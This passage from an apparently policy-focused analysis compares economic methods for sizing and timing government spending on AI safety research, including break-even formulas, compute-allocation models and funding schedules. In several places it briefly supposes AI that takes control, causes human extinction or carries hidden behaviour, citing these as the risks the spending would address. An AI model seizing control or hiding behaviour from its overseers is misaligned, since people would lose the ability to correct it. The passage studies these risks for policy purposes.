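His baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the cutoff of 1. The product would fall below 1 if ξ or φ were a fifth as large, or if the starting risk were 0.1%. But T appears in this formula only because of the same unit mismatch. With the units matched, the condition is ξ × W < 1, and the baseline gives 0.3. Spending a full year's GDP would buy half of a benefit worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the money is better spent elsewhere.

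Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable fraction from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When he raised the upper limit on the starting risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the proportion of runs where the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

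The 33.1% depends entirely on the ranges used, so it should not be read as a one-in-three chance that spending is pointless. Jones drew ξ evenly, so in only about one run in a hundred would spending a year's GDP remove less than 1% of the removable risk. An official who thinks such low values are quite possible would get many more runs where the best spending is zero. Matching the units would also raise the share well above a third. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered (Jones).

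#### Do future generations have to count?

Much of the case for preventing extinction rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, whom finance ministries rarely count. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which Jones cites, that ministries don't need to. A catastrophe would kill people alive today, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis already values their lives highly enough to justify large sums. The budget case then depends much less on philosophy, but it still needs an estimate of what the money achieves. The table above also shows how quickly the conclusion can change when only present people count and the risk is low.

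Growiec and Prettner (2026) also consider the benefits of AI in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare futures in which AI that can do every valuable job makes people vastly richer with futures in which it takes control and humanity dies out, at once or later. They ask how much a planner acting for everyone would pay to avoid extinction. With a realistic degree of risk aversion, the planner would pay large amounts even when extinction is unlikely, and might prefer not to develop such AI if the risk can't fall to zero. The planner would prefer to develop it despite the remaining risk only if extra wealth can keep raising people's wellbeing without limit, and even then would pay a great deal for safety.

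Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in safety research. Their comparison only partly supports this. A high willingness to pay shows that a solution would be worth buying, but not that research can supply one or that the next billion dollars would bring it much closer. They also leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. Including these would raise the total risk and so the value of preventing it.

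### Finding the break-even point

Break-even analysis avoids guessing how well the money works. The official begins with a sum and calculates how much it would have to achieve to cover its cost. If C is the cost, N the number of people and v the value of a statistical life, the required cut in the risk of everyone's death is

p = C / (N × v)

A $10 billion programme in the United States would break even if it lowered the risk by $10 billion / (340 million × $10 million), or about 3 in a million, for example from 1% to 0.9997%. It would also break even by saving 1,000 lives in ordinary accidents.

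| Total spending | Deaths it must prevent on average | Required cut in the risk of everyone's death |
|---|---|---|
| $84 million | 8.4 | 0.025 in a million |
| $1.1 billion | 110 | 0.3 in a million |
| $10 billion | 1,000 | 3 in a million |
| $340 billion | 34,000 | 100 in a million |
| $46 trillion (15.8% of GDP for ten years) | 4.6 million | 13,400 in a million, or 1.3% |

RAND, an American research institute, applied this method in March 2026 to a major national investment in AI trustworthiness, safety and security. The study examines whether such an investment could be worth its cost under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a page on the public voting site Society Speaks. Testing many assumptions is useful because a legislator who rejects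 one estimate of the risk can look at the result for another.

Safety research could also justify its cost by preventing accidents short of extinction. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI accidents may become a regular feature of the economy as AI agents enter systems too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. He describes earlier RAND work that sets out plausible incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. A $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it prevented ten $1 billion accidents, or cut the chance of a single $100 billion disaster by ten percentage points, even if it did nothing about extinction. Officials who find the extinction figures too speculative can therefore judge the spending by the expected accident losses it would prevent.

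The threshold depends on whose lives the government counts. A country of 34 million that counted only its own people, and valued their lives at the American figure, would need a risk reduction ten times larger to justify the same $10 billion. This is a good reason for smaller countries to pool their money, since each country's research can protect all the others.

A low threshold can make almost any programme look worthwhile. Nobody can observe a change of three in a million in the risk of extinction, so applicants could easily claim one for a weak programme. A $10 billion programme that meets the threshold may still be the wrong size, since $2 billion might achieve nearly as much, or $30 billion far more. The ministry should use the threshold as a minimum and ask applicants to explain, step by step, how their work would reach it.

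### Adding up the tasks

The third method starts with what a government wants its staff to do. IFP estimated the people, computing and contracts needed for each duty that the administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI, the American testing centre. It checked its estimates with leading evaluation organisations and compared staffing with that of similar bodies, including Britain's institute.

| Part of the $84 million budget | Cost per year |
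|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m |
| Running tests and monitoring AI developments | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2m |
| Management, support staff, overheads, contracts and compute | About $32m |

IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, or about $350,000 with benefits and other internal costs. It adds 10% to the staff bill for further overheads, then adds 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for compute. These figures imply about 185 staff and only about $5.7 million a year for compute. IFP acknowledges that using a single salary figure probably overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

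A smaller version would cost $26 million. It could run basic tests on new models and write basic standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The president's request of $27 million for 2027 would pay for roughly this version. Comparing the two versions is the most useful part of the exercise for a legislator, because it shows which tasks would be lost with less funding.

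This method needs no estimate of the risk of extinction, and an auditor can check most of its inputs. But the total will be misleading if the list of tasks is poorly chosen. IFP costed the duties in a plan that recommends actions without legally requiring them, and it didn't test whether each duty is worth its cost. The $84 million also doesn't cover the country's safety research. IFP kept its staffing estimates low for work on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack, partly because people outside government can do much of it. It says many more staff could work on these problems before each new person contributed noticeably less. This suggests that additional money there would be well spent, though IFP doesn't quantify the benefit.

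### Reserving a fixed share

Some researchers prefer a simple ratio. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors urged that a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety. The amount depends on which budget the government divides by three. The US federal government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, so a third would be about $1.1 billion.

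According to the same analysis, a national commission in 2021 wanted this spending to reach $32 billion by fiscal 2026. A third of that would have been $10.7 billion. The rule could therefore make the safety budget ten times larger with no change in the danger. The rule makes some sense, because more capability research may create more work for safety researchers. But companies do most American capability research, so a government could cut its own AI budget, and with it the safety budget, while the danger grew.

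Spending a third of AI research funding on safety would be a large change for existing funders. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the National Science Foundation's AI funding, puts robustness at about 6% a year and interpretability and fairness at about 2% each. A fixed share would give agencies a strong reason to relabel existing projects as safety research, which would let them meet the target without spending more on safety or reducing risk.

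Governments can also match the share of the total budget that another country spends. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it matched Britain's share, ten times what IFP estimates the centre's tasks would cost. The comparison may embarrass a legislature into acting, but much of a testing centre's work costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, since both have to test the same models.

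### Why the answers are so far apart

The highest annual figure here, 29.5% of GDP, is about 100,000 times IFP's $84 million. Better data on the value of life would barely narrow that gap, because Jones's range for it is only $5 million to $15 million. The effectiveness of spending, which nobody has measured, matters far more.

Under Jones's baseline curve, a programme that adds $1 billion a year for ten years cuts the risk of everyone's death by about 1.2 in a million, well short of the 3 in a million needed to break even. If instead every 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, as in his first estimate, and current spending is $100 million a year, the same programme cuts the risk by about 237 in a million and repays its cost about 80 times over. Both calculations start with a 1% risk and value a life at $10 million. The results differ by a factor of about 200 because the second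 calculation assumes that early research is especially productive, while the first bases effectiveness on what an entire year's GDP could do.

The second assumption also shows why a high average return can't justify unlimited growth. Raising spending from $100 million to $34 billion a year would cost about $340 billion over the decade and bring benefits of about $1.9 trillion. Doubling it again would cost another $340 billion but bring only about $220 billion. The second expansion would lose money, even though the two together would return far more than they cost. A ministry should therefore judge each increase by its own benefits and costs. It also has to consider how fast the research field can absorb new money, which none of these formulas includes.

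The figures also cover different things. In Jones's model, "mitigation" is anything that lowers the risk. His main comparison is with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3%, mostly by reducing economic activity. Jones cautions that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. For AI, mitigation could include tighter security at data centres, stocks of vaccines, or the income a country loses by delaying a dangerous model. Research may be a small part of mitigation, so it is a mistake to quote a percentage of GDP from Jones as the proper budget for research grants, even if every number in the model is right.

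### Choosing a method for the decision

Costing the tasks works best for setting the annual budget of an existing agency. A committee that wants to raise CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million can ask what the extra $74 million would pay for, then use break-even analysis as a check. To break even, the increase would have to prevent about seven deaths a year, or cut the annual risk of everyone's death by 22 in a billion. A committee that doubts the increase would achieve even this should look for specific tasks to remove.

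Break-even analysis is better for a new national programme whose size is already under discussion, because it lets people with very different views of AI risk argue about the same number. The sponsor should state how much the programme must reduce risk to break even, give a range for the reduction it might achieve, and show which part of that range is based on judgment. If the programme breaks even only under the most hopeful assumptions, a smaller first stage would cost less and show more about how well the programme works.

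Cost-benefit models help a finance ministry decide whether to fund AI safety as a minor science programme or as one of its largest national commitments. They can also show which disagreement matters most. For example, someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 1% would reach opposite conclusions from Jones's corrected baseline, so the ministry should examine that difference before it refines the discount rate. The models are poor guides to the exact amount to spend. Jones also asks whether a tax on AI chips could fund the research.

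A fixed share makes sense mainly as a minimum that protects safety research from yearly bargaining. The law would have to define both the share and the budget it applies to, and an outside body should check which projects count. The law should also set a minimum in dollars, so that a cut to capability research doesn't automatically reduce safety funding. A government that set the dollar minimum at $84 million, for instance, could keep its testing centre fully staffed while it debated the size of a larger research programme.

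## Dividing money between safety and capability research

A ministry that has set a total for AI research still has to decide how to divide it between safety and capability research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the principle of "differential technological development", which is to slow down technologies that raise the risk of a catastrophe for all humanity and speed up those that lower it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the principle to AI and recommends both safety research and delaying dangerous systems to give researchers more time. This advice gives a direction for moving money but not an amount. Economic models offer more guidance on the amount, although most describe a whole economy or a single company.

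### Redirecting researchers with a subsidy

Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the way incentives steer researchers towards one technology or another. The best-known environmental model, by Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous (2012) in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, concerns clean and dirty energy. Researchers work where an invention earns the larger profit. Dirty energy starts with better technology and a larger market, so it attracts researchers, who put it further ahead. A subsidy can break this cycle. Leaving out some smaller terms, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

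R = (1 + q) × (C / D)^((1 − α)(σ − 1))

C and D are the levels of clean and dirty technology, and q is the subsidy as a share of the profit from clean research. α is the share of machines in production, and σ measures how readily customers switch between the two kinds of energy. Researchers move to clean energy when R is above 1.

Suppose α is one third, σ is 3, and clean technology is half as advanced as dirty. Without a subsidy R is about 0.4, so the subsidy has to exceed 150% of the profit from clean research. Once clean technology reaches 90% of the dirty level, about 15% is enough, and after it overtakes dirty technology, researchers keep working on it without a subsidy. A temporary subsidy can therefore have a permanent effect. The longer a government waits, the larger the subsidy it needs, because dirty technology keeps improving.

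Part of this applies to AI. Many of the same people could do either safety or capability research, and they respond to pay and access to compute. Knowledge in both fields builds on earlier work, so early support can make later projects easier.

The assumption about customers mostly fails. Clean electricity replaces dirty electricity, but safety research doesn't replace capability research, because customers want a model that is both safe and capable. Economists call such goods complements, which have a σ below 1. If σ is 0.5 and safety is half as advanced as capability, R is about 1.26 without any subsidy, so researchers have a reason to work on safety, provided customers pay for the results. This fits ordinary reliability work, which companies already fund. But there may be no customers who will pay to prevent harm to outsiders. Researchers would then leave that work when the subsidy ended,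 so the government would have to keep paying for as long as the danger lasted.

A temporary subsidy makes more sense when there are competing ways to build the same product. If developers could choose between a model whose reasoning people can inspect and one whose reasoning they can't, publicly funded research could help the inspectable design catch up. After the subsidy ended, companies would keep using that design only if it performed as well as the alternative for the same price.

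Acemoglu and colleagues also combine the research subsidy with a tax on dirty energy. A government can tax carbon by the tonne, but there is no comparable unit for measuring the hazard an AI model adds. Governments therefore have to rely more on the subsidy in AI, where some safety research also improves the dangerous technology.

### Why richer societies may shift towards safety

Economists use growth models to study how the best split changes as a society becomes richer. In Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), researchers produce either ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing, and an extra year of life becomes more valuable by comparison. Society therefore moves researchers towards saving lives and accepts slower growth. Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) cites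 the rising share of research spending that goes to health as evidence for this, but describes the evidence as correlational.

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extends the idea to catastrophes that could end civilisation. His hazard depends on total consumption C and on safety goods H, such as pollution controls or laboratory protection:

hazard = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

ε measures how strongly consumption and its technologies raise the hazard, β measures how strongly safety goods lower it, and k is a constant. If ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, doubling both C and H raises the hazard by about 7%. Doubling C while quadrupling H lowers it by about 13%. Risk therefore depends on which grows faster, as in Bostrom's principle.

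Aschenbrenner also derives the best split of workers between the two sectors:

safety workers / consumption workers = β × hazard × v / (1 − ε × hazard × v)

Here v is the value of life in years of consumption. If ε and β are both 0.5, the hazard is 0.1% a year, and v is 180, the figure Jones uses for AI risk, then about 9% of workers should produce safety. If v doubles as people become richer, the share rises to about 18%. The split of researchers follows a similar formula, with an adjustment for how knowledge grows in each field.

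This shift towards safety can make risk rise at first and then fall. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety (Aschenbrenner 2020). The shift isn't inevitable. If safety goods are powerful and extra consumption loses value slowly, the best share of researchers in safety falls towards zero, because the risk falls anyway. If consumption raises the hazard much faster than safety lowers it, a catastrophe may be unavoidable however researchers are split.

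These are also the choices of a well-informed planner. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could block the move to safety. A ministry that expects dangerous AI within a few years can't wait for rising incomes to produce a larger safety budget.

### When faster progress lowers risk

Growth can also reduce risk by shortening a dangerous period. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) separates "state risk", which comes from living with a given level of technology, from "transition risk", which comes from developing the next one. Suppose state risk creates a hazard of 0.5% a year at some stage of technology. Ten years at that stage add 5 percentage points of cumulative hazard, the sum of the yearly hazards. If faster growth shortens the stage to five years, it adds only 2.5 points.

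By contrast, doubling the speed of progress leaves total transition risk unchanged if the yearly hazard also doubles, because the hazard lasts half as long. If the hazard rises faster than the speed, faster progress increases the total risk. In a presentation of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an exponent to describe how the hazard rises with speed. With an exponent of 1.5, doubling the speed raises total transition risk by about 41%, unless policy also becomes more cautious.

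Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In *AI acceleration*, the newsletter Faster, Please! uses this research to argue for faster AI development. But the result for state risk holds only if every technology that affects the hazard speeds up together.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. The yearly hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time in years. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5%. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5 while safety measures stay on schedule, cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero. A grant for AI capability research speeds up one technology, so this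 example fits such a grant better than a case where everything speeds up together.

### Three uses for a company's compute

In growth models, the trade-off is between safety and consumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies a more immediate trade-off, in which an AI company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Any extra compute for safety has to come from the other two.

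The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it clearly outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving capability research's share of compute lengthens the period by only 4.1 months.

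The hazard at any moment is

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Step risk is the danger from each advance in capability, much like transition risk. S is safety knowledge, which lowers every later hazard in the same proportion. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

where s is the share of compute in safety research. Half of normal learning therefore needs no dedicated compute, for example because the company learns from models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

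A regulator minimises the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) covers when a regulator can promise both a limit on risk and a deadline.

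### Who should give up compute

Compute for safety research can come from customer service or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service during the takeoff period but doesn't delay new capabilities. If it comes from capability research instead, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but people also live longer with each dangerous level of capability.

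Gan compares the two sources at a compute split of 50% for capability research, 14.8% for safety and 35.2% for customers. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point into safety.

| Source of the extra point | Fall in cumulative hazard | Cost in customer services (index units) | Hazard removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the compute it frees | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
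| Capability research, if customers can't later use more than their original share | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Whether safety research should take compute from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers can use once the takeoff period ends and the company no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use all of the freed compute, their share rises from 45% to 95%. They then lose a lot with every month the end of takeoff is delayed, and would lose less by giving up some compute earlier. If their share stays at 45%, they lose little from a delay, so some of the compute should also come from capability research.

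The two sources cost the same when customers' later share is 63.5%, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Customers are the cheaper source above that threshold, and capability research is cheaper below it. The threshold is not a recommended budget share, and it depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change from the baseline | Funding threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
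| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Research speed responds weakly to compute (exponent 0.3) | 98.2% |
| Research speed rises in proportion to compute | 41.1% |
| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Extra customer services lose value faster (exponent 0.25) | 239.9% |
| Extra customer services lose value more slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% |
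| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Takeoff takes 36 months | 60.9% |

When the threshold is above 95%, capability research is the cheaper source however much compute customers can use later. The answer changes at a research share of about 64%, and estimates of real companies' spending fall on both sides of that share. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that the later figure favours slowing capability research. But that figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share spent on capability research could be below 64%.

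### From 75% to 51%

In the model, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Raising safety research's share of total compute from 5% to 14.8%, by taking compute from customers, lowers that chance to 57.7%. Safety then receives about 23% of the compute used for safety and capability research, still less than the third that Bengio and his co-authors urged. Anthropic estimated that in one week of 2026, about 6% of its research compute went to safety.

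Better timing brings the chance down to 51% at the same cost to customers. The company starts with more than a third of all its compute in safety and cuts that share in stages, back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. A simpler plan, which gives safety 25.8% until capability is 30% of the way to the endpoint and 5% after that, brings the chance down to 52.1%. Among the plans Gan tested, letting the company slow capability research as well would lower the 51% by at most 0.91 percentage points.

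These percentages rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It supplied the 75% and 18-month figures and judged that a stricter regime could lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have this effect. Much of the estimated benefit of safety spending therefore depends on how far the pause is assumed to lower the risk. If the pause lowered it to only 50%, the best customer-funded plan would leave the risk at 58.1% instead of 51%.

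Readers who find 75% far too high can still use the relative result. By the same method, the plan lowers a 25% chance to 13.8% and a 5% chance to 2.6%. It removes almost half of the cumulative hazard in each case because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive in all of them.

#### Why safety comes early

Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the future danger. Using compute for safety early also takes less away from customers, because later models will make each unit of compute more useful. Gan shows that when no minimum or maximum share constrains the split, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10.5% a month in the baseline.

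The opposite could hold if the productivity of safety research grew by more than 5.5% a month as models improved. Such growth is conceivable, since some dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger models, but nobody has measured it.

The growth models move resources towards safety over time because people in them value extra consumption less as they become richer. In Gan's model, which moves resources away from safety, the regulator gives services the same weight at every date, and the danger ends with the takeoff period. Gan also assumes that a 5% share of the company's compute produces the same amount of learning however large the total is. If larger absolute amounts of compute made safety research faster, the case for early spending would be weaker.

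#### Fixing the split in advance

A regulator may have to set the split before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests this with 13 versions of the model. Some make safety research less productive, some make old knowledge less useful for new AI models, and some let the danger continue after the takeoff period. The regulator picks one split and keeps it.

In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the chance of catastrophe under the chosen fixed split is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than if the regulator had chosen from the same fixed splits with full knowledge. But if the hazard continues at full strength after the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe is 99.25% even with the chosen split.

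### What carries over to a public budget

In Gan's model, a regulator controls how one company uses its compute, and cutting capability research is attractive because it gives extra time. A ministry that funds grants usually controls only its own money. Cutting its capability grants would free money for safety research but would barely slow the leading companies. The US Energy Department's $293 million for AI in science equals about 0.1% of a year's private investment in American AI. By Gan's square-root rule, taking 0.1% of compute away from capability research would delay an 18-month takeoff by less than half a day.

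The 63.5% threshold therefore has little use in a grant budget. It could matter to a government that regulates companies' use of compute or runs its own large AI project. Enforcing the threshold on companies would require records that they may not keep. Anthropic, for example, plans its compute as a single pool, and its 6% estimate relies on rough labels for one week's work.

The argument for early safety research applies better to public funding, because new knowledge can reduce later hazards no matter who paid for it. Public researchers may need months to publish results, and companies may need more time to adopt them, which strengthens the case for starting early. The result about fixed splits also applies in a limited way. A ministry can protect part of the budget for safety research before it has a precise measure of how productive that research is, but it should check whether the projects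 also advance capability.

### Safety work that also raises capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. A ministry that counted all such work as safety research would overstate how far its budget favours safety.

Scores on some safety tests rise with general capability, so a developer could report progress on safety merely by training a larger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined dozens of language models' results on general tests into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely safety test scores followed it. Scores on tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge rose strongly with capability. A measure of whether models' stated confidence matched their accuracy followed capability much less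 closely. On a test of dangerous knowledge, more capable models got worse safety scores.

Because of these correlations, a higher safety score is weak evidence of successful safety research unless the evaluator compares models of similar capability. The correlations don't show that safety research caused the gains in capability. The models studied are also now old, and the pattern may differ for current ones.

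In the versions of Gan's model with this spillover, each unit of safety compute speeds up capability as much as 0.2 units of capability compute. If customers can use all the freed compute later, the fixed split does up to 5.9 percentage points worse than an informed choice. Learning whether the spillover exists would remove that loss, but learning whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it.

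Spillover can justify more safety research. Suppose a company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 14.5% to safety research and 35.5% to customers. With a spillover of 0.2, it could move about 2.4 percentage points from capability research to safety research without changing when capabilities arrive or reducing customers' share.

A ministry that can't reduce companies' capability research faces a harder trade-off. The value of £1 of safety research is

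B + χ × V

where B is its direct safety benefit, χ is the spillover, and V is the net value to society of £1 of capability research. V is negative if the harm exceeds the benefits. Suppose B is £5 and χ is 0.2. If V is £3, the safety research is worth £5.60. If V is −£30, it is worth −£1, and the ministry shouldn't fund it in that form. The ministry could restrict publication of the parts that mainly help capability, or choose projects with less spillover, such as the security of model files.

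### The case for funding capability research

Capability research can bring large benefits, and a budget that counts only its risks will give it too little money. Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his model, faster science that carries no risk of ending civilisation is worthwhile if it adds less than about 0.15 percentage points to the annual death rate, or about 12 million extra deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. The forecasts he uses are well below that level.

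The answer changes when Clancy includes the risk that civilisation ends. He uses forecasts from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting contests. The specialists' estimate of annual extinction risk is about 140 times higher than the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the specialists' estimate implies that faster science is a mistake if the future is worth more than 100 years of today's social welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimate.

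His 70-fold return doesn't apply directly to AI capability research, because it is an average for all of science and his risk estimates concern engineered viruses. He leaves out risks from advanced AI partly because companies, rather than universities, drive its progress. Public funding for capability research is also harder to justify because it may pay for work those companies would have done anyway.

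Some capability research itself reduces risk. Better models can help researchers develop vaccines and find software flaws before attackers do. Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because people can learn so much from models in use. AI that remains under human control might also help make its successors safe.

A deeper objection is that governments can't separate useful from dangerous research for long. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that any such separation would probably break down within a decade, but replies that even a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is close. The objection is stronger against banning a whole field than against moving grants between projects, because moving grants can help even if the separation is imperfect.

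A ministry can compare the two kinds of research by estimating what an extra pound of public money would add. Suppose £1 of capability research brings £10 of benefits and £2 of harm, but companies would have funded 80% of it anyway. A £1 grant then adds 20p of research, worth £1.60. Suppose £1 of safety research brings £4 of direct benefits and has a spillover of 0.2, which adds another £1.60, and companies would have funded only 20% of it. A £1 grant then adds 80p of research, worth about £4.50. The safety grant is therefore the better use of public money, even though £1 of capability research is worth more to society.

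The comparison could instead favour capability research that companies neglect, such as a model that detects a rare disease with few paying patients. If companies would have funded only 10% of that work and its benefits and harms were the same, the £1 grant would be worth £7.20, and the ministry should fund it before the safety project.

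## Deciding how much to spend early and how much later

Safety research done now protects people for longer than research done in five years' time, but later researchers may have better tools and a clearer view of the danger. Suppose a ministry can spend its last £1 million on safety research in either of two periods. The hazard is h1 in the first period and h2 in the second. Knowledge gained early lowers the hazard in both periods, but a fraction d of it goes out of date before the second. The same money spent in the second period buys g times as much knowledge. Early spending is better if

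h1 + (1 − d) × h2 > g × h2

With hazards of 1% and 4% and a decay of 20%, the left side is 4.2% and the right side is 4% times g. Waiting is therefore better if g exceeds 1.05, meaning that later research is more than 5% more productive. The threshold is low because most of the danger comes in the second period, when later research also protects people. If the hazard were 4% in both periods, g would have to exceed 1.8. If the second hazard were ten times the first, waiting would be better even if later research were slightly less productive.

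### What the example leaves out

The formula applies only to the last £1 million, so it doesn't show how to divide a whole budget. The first projects in any year are usually better than the last ones, so spending everything in one period wastes money. If knowledge rises with the square root of spending, the best ratio of early to late spending in this example is (1.05 / g)². A ministry that expects later research to be twice as productive (g = 2) should still spend about 22% of its money early.

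The example also assumes that research helps immediately. If results take half a period to reach developers, early research has no effect for half of the first period, but later research has no effect for half of the second, when the hazard is four times higher. The threshold for g then rises from 1.05 to 1.85.

Some work has to happen in sequence. Researchers need a reliable way to detect hidden behaviour in a model before a regulator can write a standard for it, and the regulator needs the standard before it can train inspectors. If each step takes two years, the whole job takes six, and a large budget in the fifth year can't make up for a late start.

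Early spending can also change g. Cheaper compute or automated research may raise g whatever the ministry does, but later research also depends on people trained earlier and on knowing which approaches failed. If the ministry delays funding for that training and early research, the better opportunities it is waiting for may not appear.

### A funder that can save

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, extend the problem to every year up to 2100. They imagine a philanthropist who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder divides it among research, influence over AI developers, and savings. With their central estimates, the three stocks change each year by

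money: r × M − x − z

research: x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

influence: c × z^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

M, R and I are the stocks of money, research and influence, and x and z are yearly spending on research and influence. Doubling research spending raises that year's new research by only 23%. Research loses 3% of its value a year and influence loses 25%. The return on savings, r, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The factor c falls as more groups compete to influence developers.

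Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparation increases, the chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The funder chooses the spending that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over AGI's possible arrival dates and discounted at 2% a year for other disasters that could make the work useless.

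The table shows the best average share of capital for the funder to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Two cases appear as ranges because the article gives more than one figure for them.

| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022) | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | About 25% | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium (10%) | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
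| Hard (4%) | About 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, funders spent at most 3%. The best rate is always higher if AGI arrives sooner, but the effect of the problem's difficulty depends on the arrival date. If AGI is close, a harder problem raises the best rate because there is no time to save. If AGI is further away and the problem is hard, it is better to let capital grow until the funder can spend enough to reach the point where extra money helps most. The best rate is also higher if returns to extra spending diminish more slowly.

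Timing matters most when AGI is near. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raises the chance of success by about 39% in relative terms in the medium case with arrival around 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with arrival around 2050. When Cook varied nearly all the inputs at random, using few samples, the best fixed rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

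The inputs are now old, and most were guesses. Cook, who chose them, says he spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes no more. The forecast he cites had a median of 2040. His total for the available money included the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. The model also leaves out research that other people fund, an omission that Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness.

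### Why an annual budget is different

A ministry usually has no capital fund. Its legislature approves money a year at a time, and unspent money often goes back to the treasury at the end of the year. The ministry therefore has to hope that a future legislature will pay for later research. If later research is 1.5 times as productive but the chance of getting the money is only 60%, g in the two-period example falls to 0.9, and early spending is better. CAISI faces this risk now that its two-year loan has ended.

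A government has less reason to save than a philanthropist with the same forecast, because it can still tax or borrow in an emergency after spending £100 million early. A philanthropist who spends everything by 2029 has nothing left for 2030.

If a government does create a fixed fund for several years, it can use the percentages more directly. If the balance earns no interest, spending 35% of what remains each year uses up 88% of the fund in five years. A rate of 12% uses up 47%, and a rate of 5% uses up 23%.

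### Which work to do first

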